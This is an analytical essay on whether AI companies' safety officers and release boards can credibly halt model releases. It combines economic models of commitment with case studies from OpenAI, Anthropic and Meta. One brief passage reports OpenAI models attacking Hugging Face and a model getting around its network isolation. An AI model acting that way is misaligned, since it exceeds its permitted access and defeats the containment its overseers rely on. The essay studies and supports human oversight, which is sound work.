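People in safety roles should be able to speak about safety after they leave without losing the shares they have earned. The company could still forbid them to reveal trade secrets or instructions for an attack. It should also give every safety researcher it dismisses written reasons, with a copy to the directors' safety committee. The researcher could then answer them, and colleagues could learn which rule was broken without hearing the confidential details.

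## When a threat to halt is believed

A safety officer with a secure job may be willing to stop a model, but the people building it will work differently only if they expect the stop to happen and to last. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) separates threats from warnings in *An Essay on Bargaining* and later chapters of the same book. A warning tells someone what the speaker would want to do anyway, as when a landowner who would gladly call the police tells a trespasser that he will. A threat announces something the speaker would rather not do when the time comes, such as shooting the trespasser. The trespasser has good reason to believe the warning, but he will believe the threat only if something would make the landowner carry it out.

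When a safety officer tells a development team that she will hold back any badly tested model, she is usually giving a warning, since she would want to hold it back. For the company, the same statement is often a threat. During development, executives may sincerely want the team to fear a delay, because fear makes the team careful. Once the model is finished, a delay would cost money and could no longer change how the team did the work.

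The company has some reason to accept a halt even after the team has ignored the threat, because holding back a dangerous model can still prevent an accident. Other kinds of threat usually achieve nothing when carried out after they have failed to deter.

The threat deters a team from cutting corners only if the officer is willing to order the halt, the company doesn't override her, and the team expects both. Her pay and job security affect her willingness. It is harder to ensure that the company won't override her, even when its chief executive promises in good faith to respect every halt. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds "when the chips were down".

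### What the company compares

Suppose the officer orders a delay long enough to repair a dangerous fault. Let D be the cost of the delay to the company, including any ground it loses to rivals. Let p be the chance that the unrepaired model causes serious harm, and L the loss the company itself would then suffer. Overriding the officer has a cost of its own, K, which might include resignations, bad publicity and legal penalties. By overriding her, the company saves D but pays K and, on average, p × L. If it looks only at its own finances, it overrides when

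D > K + pL.

In an invented example, the delay costs $800 million, and there is a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company $20 billion. The expected loss from the accident is $200 million, so the company respects the halt only if overriding it would cost at least another $600 million.

If the same accident would do $500 billion of harm to society, a 1% chance of it is an expected harm of $5 billion. The delay would be worth making even if its full cost, including the cost to customers who have to wait, were six times the $800 million it would cost the company. The company would still override the officer if K were below $600 million, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

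The cost of an override thus determines how dangerous a model must be before the company puts up with the delay:

| Cost of an override | The company accepts the delay if the chance of harm is at least |
|---|---|
| $0 | 4% |
| $300 million | 2.5% |
| $600 million | 1% |
| $768 million | 0.16% |
| $800 million or more | 0% (it accepts any delay) |

If the company's $800 million is the only cost of the delay, society should want the delay whenever the chance of harm is above 0.16%. When overriding the officer costs nothing, the company will release models with a chance of harm between 0.16% and 4% that society would rather it held back. An override cost of $768 million would lead the company to hold back exactly the models society wants held back. Above $800 million, the company would accept a delay even to a harmless model, and nothing would restrain an overcautious officer.

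Real executives may care about harm to strangers, or about beating a rival, more than the formula allows. They also have to estimate p, and may disagree with the officer in good faith. If she estimates 1% and they estimate 0.1%, an override must cost $780 million before they will respect her decision.

### What the team expects

Suppose a team could save $100 million by skimping on tests and safeguards, and a halt would cost $800 million. If the team treats the company's money as its own, skimping pays unless the chance of a halt is above 12.5% ($100 million divided by $800 million).

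A halt takes effect only if the officer notices the problem, orders a halt, and the company stands by her decision. Suppose she notices the problem half of the time, orders a halt in 60% of the cases she notices, and the company stands by 40% of her halts. The chance of a halt that holds is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12%, and the team would cut corners. If the company stood by half of her halts instead, the chance would be 15% and the team would do the work properly.

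Credibility is a matter of degree. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models credibility this way, with a central bank that makes a good plan but has a fixed chance of abandoning it.

The 12.5% figure also assumes that careful teams are never halted. *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (Roger Myerson, 2018) points out that a threat's deterrent effect is proportional to the chance of punishment after bad behaviour minus the chance after good behaviour. If careful teams have a 10% chance of being halted, careless teams must have a chance above 22.5% for the threat to deter them.

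This changes how the voting rules for a release board compare. Suppose careless work always produces an unsafe model and careful work a safe one. In the earlier example of three independent reviewers, a board on which any one member can stop a release would halt careless teams 50.4 percentage points more often than careful ones. With majority voting, the difference would be 79.2 points. Either rule would deter a team that could save $100 million by being careless. If carelessness saved $500 million, the difference would have to exceed 62.5 points, so only majority voting would deter it. Letting any one member stop a release catches more unsafe models but gives teams less reason to be careful.

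Myerson concludes that a promise of restraint has to be as believable as the threat. If an officer answers every repair with a new demand, developers learn that repairs don't end a delay. This is another reason to require her to state in writing what would end a halt.

The team also needs to hear the threat before it decides how to work, and its managers can commit to a launch before the officer makes her threat. Schelling notes that a threat can't deter someone who is already committed. If a company promises customers in May that it will launch on a certain date, it has made a delay more damaging before the officer sees the test results in June. Executives may do this without meaning to weaken her. The company could forbid announcing launch dates until the release board has approved the model, though its sales staff would dislike the rule.

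### An officer who wants different things

Economists studying central banks have worked on a similar problem for decades. A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break its promise once wages are set, because a burst of inflation can then raise employment for a while. Employers and workers foresee this and agree on higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

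*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that a country can benefit from appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. People believe such a banker's promise of low inflation because he would want to keep it. In Schelling's terms, the appointment turns a threat into a warning, which is a statement of what the speaker would want to do anyway.

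An AI company could likewise appoint an officer who cares more about accidents, and less about revenue, than its executives do. An officer who counted the full $500 billion of harm would want to stop any model with a chance of harm above 0.16%, so the developers would have no reason to doubt her threat to do so.

But a safety officer's preferences should not be too extreme. In Rogoff's model, the ideal central banker gives inflation a large but finite weight, because one who cared only about inflation would respond badly to a large shock. *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* gives the example of a country that suddenly has to pay for a war. Similarly, an officer who cared only about accidents might hold back a model that defenders urgently needed for repairing software that criminals were already attacking.

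Critics of Rogoff's idea object that the public can never be certain what a central banker wants. Rogoff replies that people can learn something from a candidate's career, friends and past statements. Christiano's published estimates of the danger from AI are evidence of this kind, and make it more believable that he would vote for a halt. But a company can look at the same evidence before appointing anyone, and may choose a candidate whose record suggests they will defer to the company.

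Rogoff takes a different objection more seriously: a central bank may be a "mere veil" that the government will overrule as soon as the bank seriously gets in its way. An officer's convictions make her willing to order a halt, but they don't change what the company gains by overriding her. In the example, a company that could override its officer without penalty would still release every model with less than a 4% chance of harm, however strongly she objected.

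### An override that costs something

A company can keep the right to override its safety officer but attach a penalty to using it. In *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann summarises her 1992 model of a central bank that works this way. The government can overrule or dismiss the banker but suffers political damage if it does. In normal times, overruling him isn't worth the damage. In extreme circumstances, the banker gives the government just enough of what it wants to make overruling him pointless, so the government never has to do it.

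The same thing could happen at an AI company. Suppose the $800 million delay lasts eight weeks and costs $100 million a week, and each week of repairs removes an eighth of the danger. Each week then reduces the company's expected loss from an accident by $25 million, so its net cost is $75 million. If an override costs $300 million, the company will accept a delay of up to four weeks. If the safety officer insists on eight, the company will overrule the officer and release the model unrepaired. A sensible officer therefore asks for four weeks, and the company releases a model with half of the original danger.

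Outsiders would see no overrides if a safety committee asked only for delays that executives would accept, so a record without overrides can mislead. Kolter says nobody resisted the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested, but its members may have learned how much delay the executives will tolerate and asked for no more. Outsiders could tell only if they knew how long a delay the members thought necessary before considering what they could get.

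A central bank is mostly right to give way on its inflation target in extreme cases, because sticking to it rigidly does the most damage in a war or a financial crisis. Giving way is harder to defend at an AI company, where the safety officer does so when a delay is very expensive. Delays are likely to be most expensive for the most capable models, which may also be the most dangerous.

### Who would punish an override

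In Lohmann's account, the penalty for an override comes from an audience, meaning people who notice a broken commitment and can punish whoever broke it. She compares a couple who discuss marriage in a restaurant, and can later disagree about what they promised, if anything, with a couple whose relatives witness their vows in church.

Few people observe the release boards at AI companies. At OpenAI, perhaps only insiders would know if the chief executive rejected the advisory group's recommendation. A company could make overrides harder by promising to announce each one, with reasons, within a week.

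The effect would depend on who was paying attention. Lohmann argues that voters can remove a government but tend to punish justified and unjustified breaches alike, because they can't follow complicated excuses. Specialists can tell the difference but are too few to do much harm. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, announced a target for the money supply every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. Each time it explained why to the experts who followed its work, and its reputation did not suffer.

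If the public treated every override of a safety officer as a scandal, executives would be reluctant to overrule even an officer who was plainly wrong. Executives might then appoint more compliant officers. Embedded assessors could judge an override more fairly, but they can't make the company lose many customers.

Lohmann's solution is to combine several audiences. A company could tell everyone that it had overridden its officer and give the full reasons to outside assessors, who would say publicly whether they found them adequate. Myerson thinks the best judges of whether someone has kept a commitment are neither under that person's control nor fundamentally hostile to them. An assessor who could lose access for an unwelcome opinion would be too dependent on the company, while a group that wanted the company to close would presumably condemn every override.

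Publicizing every halt might also make the officer hesitate to order one, because news of even a few days spent checking an odd result could alarm investors. The company should therefore announce overrides quickly but could report ordinary halts as yearly totals.

A written record would help too. Schelling describes police tickets that are numbered and cannot be erased. The police officer writes down the car's number before speaking to the driver, who then has nothing to gain by threatening him. Before meeting the executives, a safety officer could enter her refusal and her reasons in a record that goes automatically to the directors and the assessors. The executives could still overrule her, but they could not talk her into pretending she had never objected.

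### How exact the conditions should be

Schelling advises leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying out a threat. If the line that triggers it is vague, both sides will find it convenient to agree afterwards that nobody crossed it.

By this standard, the published frameworks were weak at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 developers and found that most had no clear, binding commitment to halt development if their safety measures proved insufficient. The best four scored 50% on this point, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Meta clearly committed to stopping, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so the obligation might lapse if a rival released a similar model. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves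 the company almost complete discretion. Anthropic, one of the best four, had committed to pause training, but it replaced that commitment with narrower ones two months later.

Myerson worries about wording a threat too precisely. No finite set of words can describe exactly what the person making the threat wants, and someone may find an equally harmful way to comply with the wording. He would rather state general principles and let fair-minded observers interpret them. An AI developer, for example, could adjust a model until it scored just below a numerical threshold without making it much safer.

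Both are right about part of the problem, and a company can use both kinds of condition. A missing test or a crossed threshold could stop a release automatically, so the executives would have nothing to argue about. The officer could also stop a model on general grounds, so developers would gain little by meeting only the letter of the rules.

### Reputation

A company might respect a halt so that its staff will expect it to respect the next one. Suppose an override convinced every team that halts were negotiable, and the careless work that followed cost the company $40 million on each of its next 15 models. Ignoring interest, the override would cost $600 million, which is just enough to deter it in the example. The company would need no contract or outside enforcement, though Schelling notes that people can stake a reputation on such decisions only if similar ones keep coming up.

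Rogoff warns that reputation can be quite fragile. Theoretical models of reputation usually have many possible outcomes, including one in which no reputation develops. Overriding a halt harms the company only if it changes what people believe. If the developers already assume that halts are for show, they learn nothing new from another override, and it does the company very little harm. The company then has little reason to respect a halt, so the developers' assumption proves correct.

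A company can build this kind of reputation only by accepting halts it would have preferred to avoid. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra did little to build one, because the company presented it as its own choice. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### Contracts and who can cancel them

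A company could sign a contract that requires it to pay a fixed sum if it overrides the officer. Schelling shows that such a penalty works only above a certain size. If nothing else deterred an override, a $500 million penalty in the example would be too small, because the company would still be better off overriding the officer and paying it. A penalty of $600 million would be enough.

The company has some reason to choose the smaller figure. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, observe that policymakers hold back from strong commitments because breaking them would be damaging. The company may be acting in good faith, since nobody can foresee every case in which an override would be right. But a company that sets its own penalty will be tempted to pick one it can afford.

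A company can also take back much of what it grants. It might dissolve the release board, shorten its reviews or negotiate a new contract with it. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), by the economist Bennett McCallum, argues that contracts between a government and its central bank "merely relocate" the temptation to break a promise, because the government must now resist breaking or changing the contract. Jensen's *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (1997) likewise found that appointing a banker with different preferences doesn't solve the problem if the government can reverse the appointment at no cost. Adding a cost of replacing the banker improved the results in his model, but the ideal policy became even less credible.

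In *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, Giordani and Spagnolo reply to McCallum that political institutions can slow renegotiation, reduce the gains from it, or prevent it. Rogoff also thinks an independent central bank is useful even if the legislature can revoke its charter, as long as revoking it takes time.

A slow process for changing a release board's powers could be particularly useful to the board, because many of the delays it wants are short. If a change takes 12 weeks, the company can't use it to escape an eight-week delay. For longer delays, the company could adopt a rule that changes never apply to a model already under review. OpenAI's memorandum with California provides little of this protection, because it sets no minimum notice period for changes to the safety committee's authority.

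A waiting period also needs somebody who will insist on it. Rogoff points out that if a legislature were unanimous, nobody would want to use the rules that let members stall. Similarly, if a company's executives, directors and investors all want a launch, they may agree to waive the waiting period. A release board could also agree to forgive a penalty that the company owes it.

At least one person with the right to object should therefore come from outside the company, and any penalty for overriding an objection should go to someone who gains nothing from the launch. The company might deposit the money in advance with a trustee, who would pass it to an unrelated charity if the company overrode an objection. For a government project, Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that an act of Congress give the board its legal authority, which would prevent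 the project's managers from withdrawing that authority.

### Short delays and total halts

Threatening to end all aid to a country may fail because the recipient doesn't believe the donor would do something so painful to both of them. Schelling suggests instead cutting the aid slightly for each small misuse of funds. The donor can bear to carry out these smaller threats, and each time it does, the next one becomes more believable.

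Short halts have the same appeal but deter less. The table continues the example in which each week of a halt costs $100 million and removes an eighth of the danger, and cutting corners saves the team $100 million.

| Length of the halt | Cost of the delay | An override must cost at least | The team is careful if the chance of a halt is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $100 million | $75 million | 100%, so never |
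| 2 weeks | $200 million | $150 million | 50% |
| 4 weeks | $400 million | $300 million | 25% |
| 8 weeks | $800 million | $600 million | 12.5% |

Doubling the length of a halt halves the chance of a halt needed to deter a team from being careless, but it doubles what an override must cost for the company to stand by the halt. A single one-week halt deters nobody, because even if it were certain, it would only cancel out what the team had saved by being careless. Repeated checks can solve this. If a careless team went through four checks during development, each with a 50% chance of a one-week halt, it would lose $200 million on average. The company would stand by each halt as long as overriding it cost at least $75 million.

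This depends on the executives judging each halt separately. If they expect the officer to renew a one-week halt seven times, they are in effect facing an eight-week delay and may override it at once. The officer will get more cooperation if most of her one-week halts end after a week.

Developers can proceed in small steps too. Schelling notes that someone who faces only one large punishment may divide an act into pieces, none of which seems serious enough to trigger it. If a board can only stop the whole project, a team might offer a model to 100 customers, then 1,000, then 10,000, and the board might let each step pass. A board that can also order short halts has a reasonable response to each step.

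A halt can be limited in scope as well as in time. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 applied to the training of its most advanced models. A company can sustain such a pause more easily than a complete shutdown because it can keep selling its existing products. OpenAI said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). This condition depends entirely on OpenAI's own confidence. A clearer one would have named the safeguards, so that developers knew what to build and outsiders could check whether they had built it.

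Some dangers are too serious for partial measures. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a four-week delay that removes half of the danger is not enough, so a board also needs the power to order a total halt. A history of short halts will make the threat of a total halt somewhat more believable, because developers will have seen executives accept the officer's decisions. But accepting a loss of $100 million doesn't prove that executives would accept one of $800 million.

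### When the stakes are largest

Most of these methods work best when a delay is moderately expensive. Suppose delaying a much more valuable model would cost $8 billion, while an override would still cost $600 million and an accident would still cost the company $20 billion. The company would accept the delay only if the chance of harm were at least 37%.

The company might lose more from an accident with such a model, but it can't lose more than it is worth. An accident that bankrupts the company costs its shareholders the same whether it harms a thousand people or a million. The gap between the company's interest and society's is therefore widest for the worst accidents.

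Reputation also restrains executives less when the stakes are higher. The $600 million in the example came from careless work on the next 15 models. Executives who believed the present model would put them permanently ahead of their rivals might not worry much about the next 15. Public disapproval could also fail to restrain them, for instance if the public learned of the override only after the harm, or if a government that wanted the model for military use welcomed its release.

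Estimates of the danger also become less reliable. A company can use millions of past conversations to measure how often its products give offensive answers. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so honest experts' estimates may differ by a factor of ten or more. Executives who want to launch can then rely on the most optimistic expert without lying.

One partial remedy is to have the disagreement earlier, when delay costs the company less. Before a large training run begins, the company can usually put its computers to other uses, no customers are expecting the model, and nobody has announced a launch date. The company might be unwilling to pay $300 million to override an officer at that point, but willing on the eve of a launch, when a delay would cost it more than that. An officer who can refuse to let the run start, or make it conditional on particular safeguards, may therefore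 be believed when a threat to stop the finished model would not be. But she would have to decide before anyone had tested what the model could do.

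## What happened when someone tried to stop

As far as outsiders know, a body independent of management has openly overruled the head of a leading AI company only once. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later. In most of the other known cases, executives chose to stop something themselves, or nobody stopped it.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

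In 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole company and could dismiss its chief executive without the investors' consent. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

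The directors' complaint concerned safety, though they weren't trying to hold back a particular model. Helen Toner, one of the four, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

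More evidence came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Directors and executives testified that Altman had resisted the board's oversight (Gold and Delouya, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who played a major part in Altman's dismissal, said he had spent months gathering evidence beforehand. Altman conceded that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but testified that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't show whether the directors were right about Altman.

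OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his replacement. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and any employees who left with him, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. Over 700 of about 770 OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever signed it too, although he had helped remove Altman.

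A threat to resign is usually hard to believe, because the people making it would lose their salaries and the work they care about. Microsoft's offer spared the staff most of that loss. If they resigned, they could continue much the same work under the same boss, and the directors would be left overseeing a company with about 70 employees.

Murati also changed sides. By many accounts she had played an important part in the events leading to the dismissal, but she soon began working for Altman's return, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of Twitch. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours, according to The Verge Today. In one, Altman wrote that Adam D'Angelo, a director, was seeking agreement on a new board, but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo his proposal "doesn't work". Altman was thus negotiating, with a major investor's help, over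 who would oversee him. He returned with the support of a reorganised board, and Toner lost her seat.

Murati defended her choice in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Toner, however, testified that Murati had been waiting to see how events would turn out, without realising that the outcome depended on her.

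If Toner is right about Murati's influence, the directors might have won with Murati's support. They also weakened their position by explaining so little. Employees had to decide within days whether to stay, and most had seen only a vague charge of dishonesty against a successful chief executive. Toner said on the podcast that staff had heard the choice was between Altman's immediate return and the destruction of the company.

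A safety committee may still be able to delay a launch, since few employees would resign over a four-week delay to one model. But if a chief executive ignores a halt, the directors' last resort is to dismiss him, and OpenAI's directors could not sustain a dismissal when most of the staff and the company's main partner opposed them.

### The India test and GPT-4 Turbo

A company can also avoid a refusal by not asking for approval. Before GPT-4 came out, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India without the board's approval.

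Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who gave up equity so he could criticise the company, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed his account. Kokotajlo also said the safety board did nothing to stop the wider release after it found out. OpenAI's directors heard about the missing approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, according to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025).

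The test was small, and there is no evidence that it caused serious harm. But Microsoft already had the model and could run it on its own computers, so the board's approval right depended on Microsoft's staff remembering or choosing to ask. Better voting rules wouldn't fix that weakness. It would be safer if the software for releasing a model required a code that only the board could issue.

Murati testified about another attempt to avoid the internal safety board. As Harrison Dupré reports, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board's review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed this was true, she answered no.

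Her testimony concerns what Altman told her and does not establish that the model skipped its review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Molo asked an expert witness to assume this was true, and the witness gave an opinion only on what it would mean if it were. Either way, a release board needs to hear directly from the lawyers when someone claims that a model is exempt from the board's review.

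### Kolter's two delays

Zico Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback. This is the best evidence that an independent body has delayed a model. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, so the requests came from outside the company's management. Not For Private Gain cites the testimony as its evidence for rating OpenAI compliant with its promise to let the committee halt releases.

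Nobody has published which models the committee delayed, when, why or for how long. Two delays of three days would have made little difference to OpenAI, but a two-month delay at the wrong time might have let a rival launch first. Executives might also have been planning to wait past the original launch dates anyway.

Kolter testified under oath, which makes his account more reliable than an interview, but OpenAI was a defendant and had an interest in showing that its nonprofit still exercised control.

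He also said the committee had often asked for more data "prior to final review", and that this had delayed models too. This is less dramatic, but it may be better evidence of the committee's power. If managers regularly delayed launches while the committee asked questions, the launches seem to have needed its approval. But the managers may have waited out of courtesy, and nobody knows what they would have done if they had been in a hurry.

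### The clearance of GPT-6 Astra

The committee presumably cleared GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September 2026, because California's memorandum gives the committee the right to approve safety decisions, and releasing OpenAI's first model at the Critical level was surely one. But OpenAI did not say in *Path to Astra* or its launch posts whether the committee voted or what conditions it set.

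The committee would have had some evidence from outside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which also examined how easily people could monitor the model. The committee would have had less guidance on how much protection was enough. OpenAI had not yet added safeguards for Critical models to its Preparedness Framework, and Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising Astra's safeguards as it needed them.

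If the committee voted, it had to judge both the model and the standard for judging it. Paul Christiano, now one of its most technically expert members, joined six days after the launch. A vote in favour could reflect careful review, deference to management, or an honest belief that the benefits outweighed the risks, so outsiders couldn't tell from it whether the committee could have refused.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

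OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its models attacked Hugging Face, and kept a larger run on hold until 28 August. In September it halted training of its most capable models for 11 days after another model got around its network isolation. As far as the public knows, management made these decisions. No reviewer has claimed to have ordered either pause, and OpenAI has not described any disagreement about them.

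OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters at the Astra launch that the company had to be "willing to slow down or withhold further scaling" when it lacked confidence in safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The pauses are some evidence of that willingness. But pausing over their own worries doesn't show that executives would also pause when only a reviewer is worried.

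OpenAI also had other reasons to be cautious that summer. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by the time OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August. A second attack during an investigation would have been very damaging, so even executives who cared only about the company might have paused.

The effect of the lost time is hard to measure. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a disadvantage, but it hasn't published an estimate of how large. The summer pause did not prevent Astra from launching 16 days after OpenAI announced it.

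On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The awkward timing makes the decision more impressive. But customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said more models were coming soon. Holding back an upgrade under these conditions costs much less than holding back the company's only flagship.

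Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke for the company about the decision. OpenAI hasn't said whether her team persuaded executives to wait or executives decided and asked her to explain it. News reports differed on how long the stop would last. Israel National News wrote that OpenAI had decided against releasing the model, whereas Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay. OpenAI said the model needed more time.

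Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had called the summer's slowdowns at AI companies "a good first step". He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism also applies to the September decisions. OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, so its rivals and its own reviewers had no rule for predicting what it would do next time.

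### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If he is right, the delay is better evidence of a company's willingness to pause than OpenAI's summer pause, which followed a public disaster.

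The delay was still a management decision. Amodei wrote that "we" had decided, without mentioning the Responsible Scaling Officer, the directors or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer may have approved or proposed the delay. In February, Anthropic had dropped its earlier pledge to pause, and Amodei presents the delay as voluntary. He said the company would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory in January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

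Tech Trenches makes the strongest case for scepticism. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the run begin, so the company is the only source for both ends of the delay. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

However, the blog also gives a good reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic disclosed it on 26 October in a filing made before it sold shares to the public, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. The filing described a delay of more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. The November essay added alignment as a reason. Theft would hurt Anthropic's business as well as public safety, so the company had a commercial motive for at least part of the delay.

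In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the usual gap is three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it. Tech Trenches reports that the company's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day anyway, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

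The lost weeks may overstate the disruption, because Anthropic stopped before training began, when a delay does the least harm. Some of the disruption is harder to see. UNN reports that Anthropic moved more people to safety and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. It also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which its researchers would otherwise have been using.

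Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances can leave it little choice in ways that aren't obvious. For example, a company short of chips might say it was delaying a run for safety when it could not have started on time anyway. There is no sign that this happened here, but outsiders would have trouble ruling it out. METR could help, since its staff have access to Anthropic's internal systems and might be able to check the original schedule.

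Anthropic has delayed releases for longer. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure the new technology was safe. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than four months before Claude's public launch, so Anthropic may have given up the chance to be first with a popular chatbot. That would be a large loss, although nobody knew at the time how popular chatbots would become.

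Anthropic also held back Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for the public, from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that by waiting, the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". An unauthorised group still gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it in April. A release board that refuses a public launch therefore also needs to check who can already use the model and how well the company is guarding it.

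Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission, and the delays to Claude and Mythos support his claim. Those delays are evidence about the people now in charge, and a new chief executive might make different choices. We can't tell from them whether a safety officer could have forced a delay on Amodei.

### Meta's delay

Meta also delayed a model, Muse, in 2026. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, so it served as an example of a company managing its own risks. It is unclear whether anyone other than management asked for the delay, or what Meta lost by it.

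### The cases compared

| Case | Who acted | Did management object? | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | OpenAI's nonprofit directors | Altman and most staff opposed it | Five days | Nearly cost OpenAI most of its staff |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Nobody stopped it | Microsoft proceeded without approval | No delay | None |
| Two delayed OpenAI models | The Safety and Security Committee | No, according to its chair | Not public | Not public |
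| OpenAI's summer pause, 2026 | Apparently management | No known objection | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Lost training time |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Apparently management | No known objection | 11 days | A competitive disadvantage, according to OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Apparently management | No known objection | No end date announced | A planned launch |
| Meta's Muse, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
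| First version of Claude | Apparently management | No known objection | About six months | Perhaps an early lead in chatbots |
| Mythos, 2026 | Apparently management | No known objection | February to June | Part of a lead of several months |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Apparently management | No known objection | At least six weeks | Lost time; staff moved to safety work |

The table contains no case in which a reviewer ordered a model held back and the order stood despite executives' objections. Such a case would be the best evidence that a reviewer can force a stop.

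### What these cases can prove

Kolter's testimony of two delays and no pushback is only weak evidence that his committee is strong, meaning that its halts hold even when executives object. A weak committee, whose halts hold only when executives agree, will also meet no resistance if it asks only for delays they can tolerate, so the two kinds should have similar chances of compiling such a record. To use invented figures, the chance might be 60% for a strong committee and 50% for a weak one. If you thought the two kinds equally likely before the testimony, your estimate that the committee is strong should then rise from 50% to only about 55%.

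A halt that held despite open objections would be much more informative. If a strong committee had a 10% chance of producing a public case like that and a weak one had a 1% chance, perhaps because outsiders misread what happened, a single case would raise the probability that a committee is strong from 50% to 91%. The absence of such a case should lower it only slightly, to about 48%, because even a strong committee would rarely have a public dispute.

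A pause that management chose is almost no evidence of how strong the committee is, because worried executives would pause either way. It is evidence about the executives, and it could still be good news, since a company whose leaders readily stop has less need of a committee that can force them to.

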